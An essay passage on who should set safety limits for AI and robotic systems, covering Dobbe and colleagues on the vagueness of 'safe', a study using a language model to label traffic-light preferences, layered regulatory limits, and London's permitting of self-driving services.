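Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, argue that mathematical formalism alone cannot resolve what "safe" means, because the concept is vague. They compare it to the old puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap, and connect three views of such vagueness with three kinds of feedback:

- **There is an exact boundary that nobody knows yet.** Designers should then learn people's preferences, which is the aim of preference elicitation.
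- **Values have no common scale.** People then need to be able to refuse a system outright.
- **The boundary depends on how a community uses the word.** The community then has to agree on a definition, as with the various measures of fairness.

Dobbe and colleagues find each of these incomplete. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equal. Suppose somebody cannot decide whether the rescue robot should take route B, which is shorter, or route C, which avoids the fire. If the two were exactly equal, making B a tenth of a block shorter would make it the better choice. Many people would still be undecided, and for them there may be no exact exchange rate between blocks and fire zones that a questionnaire could find.

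*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, explains Chang's view that people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one of the options. If the right limit were an unknown fact, whoever could measure it best should choose it, but if it is a commitment, the choice should go to someone with the right to make commitments on behalf of the people affected. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give those people a way to object, and to treat dissent as evidence that the specification may need to change. They criticise the 2021 AI Act proposal for leaving technical solutions to the provider's discretion.

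Supporters of formal bounds can accept most of this, since a Pareto front only shows the options and someone still has to choose one. They can add that a written bound gives dissenters something specific to challenge. Because the 900-foot altitude limit was a number in a standard, the NTSB could ask for a review of it, and its investigators could simulate 300 feet instead.

The reply is good, but a bound shows only part of the choice. The simulated robots' limit of 25 doesn't show that hitting a moving object counts the same as nudging a vase. A precise figure can also discourage debate by looking more scientific than it is. Specialists could read the altitude limit long before the 2025 collision, but the committee reopened the question only afterwards. Writing the number down made the dispute possible, but someone outside the committee needed the standing to start it.

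### Letting an AI supply the preferences

If consulting people is slow, a language model could judge the options in their place. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, tested this on the traffic lights at one simulated crossroads. A person describes the goal once, in words. A small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, then reads descriptions of two short stretches of traffic and picks the one that better fits the goal, or marks the pair as uncertain. A second program learns a reward from these labels, and the traffic-light controller learns to maximise it.

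In one test, the goal was to reduce carbon emissions while keeping traffic flow the same or only marginally lower. The researchers also trained traffic lights with nine different pairs of hand-set weights and kept the best. With the language model's version, a similar number of vehicles got through, but emissions were about 65 grams of carbon dioxide a second, compared with 60 for the best weights. It did better than lights trained on either objective alone. Each training run used about 20,000 labels, which cost 10 to 20 cents.

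The program discarded the 44% of pairs for which the language model gave no clear preference. This share is unsurprising, because the program deliberately picked pairs that were hard to score. But if some of those pairs were hard because one option was better for traffic and the other for emissions, discarding them removed the comparisons most relevant to the trade-off from the lights' training.

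In another test, the goal was to balance north–south and east–west traffic. With no priority, each direction got about half of the flow. The north–south share rose to 58% when the instruction gave that direction priority because of buses, and to 77% when the instruction was to ensure a high flow there because of possible emergency vehicles.

The person supplied only a direction and a reason, and the training turned them into specific amounts, 58% and 77%. Zhao and colleagues describe the resulting policies as aligned with users, but they measured traffic and emissions, not whether any user, bus passenger or waiting driver agreed with the balance. Researchers would have to compare the labels with people's own choices before treating them as an estimate of what people would choose. Without that check, the trade-off depends partly on the language model's labels and not only on what people want.

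A person who decided that the 77% was too high could reword the instruction. That would put them back in charge, although they would be adjusting words by trial and error, much as engineers tune weights. This may be good enough for traffic lights, because a bad setting mostly causes delays and is easy to reverse. But when the limit concerns serious harm, even a model that predicted perfectly how a town would vote on the risk would not give the townspeople a chance to change their minds, or anyone to hold responsible afterwards.

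### A public limit with private choices inside it

These candidates can share the decision. A public body can set an outer limit, and users can choose within it. Suppose a regulator allows care-home robots at most 0.11 bumps per trip. Each home could then pick any trade-off from 0.02 bumps and 10 minutes per trip to 0.11 bumps and 7 minutes. The regulator has to decide only what is intolerable, and a home with frail residents can be stricter.

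The adjustable car in the CARLA study had a similar structure, with a collision penalty that users could not change. Traffic law already limits the options on real roads, which is why Tesla had to remove the rolling stop feature.

Layered limits work badly when the person choosing the level is not the person at risk. A manager who cares mainly about staff time will set every robot to 0.11, so the outer limit becomes the normal level. The regulator should therefore choose an outer limit that would be acceptable even if everyone operated at it. A limit per trip also does not cap the total number of crashes. If each car is allowed one crash per million trips, 1,000 cars making 20 trips a day each can have about seven crashes a year, and 100,000 cars can have about 730.

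An outer layer can also influence the ones inside it, because a minimum that many countries share can become the level they all choose. Draft United Nations rules for automated driving, expected to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopt them, use the competent and careful driver as their standard. The Department for Transport gives this as a reason for Britain not to set a higher standard, since developers would then face requirements beyond those they must meet elsewhere.

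People can also dispute who controls each layer. The national government grants permits for self-driving passenger services in London, but Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, must consent first. TfL already licenses the city's taxis, and the London Assembly Transport Committee wants it to license these services too. The committee doubts that safety results from American cities will apply to London's streets, and it wants TfL to consider congestion, access for disabled people and the effect on emergency services. TfL has promised to publish guidance on how it will decide. As of October 2026 it had not said when, although companies hoped to start carrying passengers before the end of the year.
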